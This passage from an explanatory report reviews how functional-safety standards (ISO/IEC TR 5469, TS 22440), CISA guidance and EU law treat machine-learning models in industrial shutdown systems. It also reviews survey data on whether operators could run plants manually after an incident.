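The early-warning model in the example would be at level C, because it changes how often the safety function has to act. The request design could also be at level C if the conventional function is good enough by itself and the plant claims no credit for the model. This seems the most defensible way to use that design, provided the plant can tolerate the extra trips.

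The report also divides AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I. Class II needs additional methods, and for Class III no adequate methods were known when the report appeared in January 2024. According to TR 5469, deep-learning models are likely to be in Class II or III. There is therefore no accepted way to use a Class III model at levels A to C, but it can be used at level D, where separation protects the safety function from the model's mistakes.

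At levels A to C, TR 5469 allows a model to learn only during development, so a detector that keeps retraining itself on new plant data would be acceptable only at level D. This restriction would also limit damage from poisoning, because corrupted data could not change a model in use that affects the safety function.

KAN criticised an earlier draft because its usage levels ignored how dangerous the whole system was. A level A1 model on a small machine would be in the same category as one in a refinery. The levels are useful for describing how a model is connected, but they can't replace a hazard analysis.

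TR 5469 gives only limited coverage to malicious inputs. It recommends that engineers evaluate how altered inputs could affect safety, and suggests adversarial training and supervision functions that take over when they detect a problem. It doesn't address how to control the malicious activity. It also warns that measures against attacks can conflict with safety requirements, as in the earlier example of an expired certificate blocking a genuine shutdown command.

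The planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440 (*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*), would add requirements. According to BSI, the British standards body, the series will include general considerations on how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. Part 1, which contains the requirements, entered the work programme in May 2024 and is listed as in development. The comment period for a committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026. A committee draft can still change considerably, so it would be premature to design a safety function around it.

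### Government guidance and EU law

The guidance from CISA and its partners is more direct than the standards. It says that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial environments, partly because they can produce plausible but false information. It also warns that AI in general may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently.

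CISA recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI changes control logic, CISA suggests points at which people can intervene, with safety thresholds or readings from other sensors. This advice suits slow decisions such as approving a new set point. In a fast emergency, waiting for a person's approval would delay the response and so act like a veto.

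The guidance recommends that any process using AI be able to fall back to conventional automation or manual operation. Plants' safety and incident-response procedures should cover how the AI system could fail and how to bypass or replace it. NSA (2025) summarises the approach as using AI only when its clear benefits outweigh the risks.

However, the guidance doesn't rule out machine learning in safety work. CISA suggests that, as operators gain experience, software safety thresholds could move from fixed set points to anomaly detection for more sophisticated faults. Given the false-alarm rates in published research, using anomaly detection for automatic shutdowns seems a long way off, though using it for warnings may be reasonable.

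The guidance is voluntary. It notes that existing AI standards mostly address office and business systems.

The European Union's AI Act will impose binding rules on high-risk uses of AI, including safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The law firm Lewis Silkin's article *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed the obligations for these uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products already covered by other EU safety laws, the date is now 2 August 2028.

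The amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), AI that only assists users or improves performance won't automatically face the high-risk obligations if its failure poses no risk to health or safety. A water utility's advisory model might therefore avoid them, though this is less certain if operators rely on it to recognise dangerous conditions. A model that could veto a shutdown would almost certainly face the obligations.

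AI in machinery must meet the EU's machinery rules instead of the overlapping requirements in the AI Act. Klüver and colleagues note that the new Machinery Regulation, which takes effect in January 2027, explicitly treats software that performs a safety function as a safety component. For some equipment, the machinery rules will therefore matter sooner than the AI Act.

### Whether people could take over

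If only the model fails, operators can fall back on the conventional controllers, which can keep running as they did before the model was installed. Operators need to take over by hand only if they can no longer trust the controllers or their readings, as might happen after they discover false data.

Few organisations seem ready for that. The earlier SANS Institute figure of 15% for full manual operation beyond 48 hours is only a rough indication. The IT Nerd took it from an industry coalition's report and doesn't give the year of the survey or the number of respondents. The question was also about full operation, so some of the other 85% might be able to run at reduced capacity.

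In a 2023 SANS Institute survey, 56% of organisations had a documented and practised plan for running in a reduced or manual capacity during a cyber incident. This is compatible with the less encouraging SANS result above, because a crew can successfully practise manual operation for an afternoon without having enough people to continue for a week.

Recovery often takes longer than 48 hours. In Christopher's survey, 22% of respondents, or about 73 organisations, had experienced an incident in the past year. After containing the incident, about 56% of them needed at least two days to remove the threat and restore operations, and 19% needed more than a month. Only 40% of the incidents disrupted operations, so many of these organisations wouldn't have needed manual control. But a plan that works for only 48 hours would be too short for many serious incidents.

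Only a third of the organisations in Christopher's survey tested or simulated recovery of their industrial systems, and 16% never formally tested their resilience plans.

CISA warns that staff who rely on an AI model may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. The agency recommends training staff to check the model's output against other evidence, such as separate temperature or vibration sensors, or what they can see and hear. A plant could also switch the model off for several days during normal operation to test whether staff can still work without it.

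The fallback for the shutdown shouldn't depend on staff. The gas vessel is safe once its inlet is closed, and the conventional function can close it without an operator. A water network or power grid is harder to make safe, because cutting off the supply can also endanger people. These systems need conventional automation that can run without the model for as long as recovery takes, since most operators apparently couldn't do the work by hand for more than two days.
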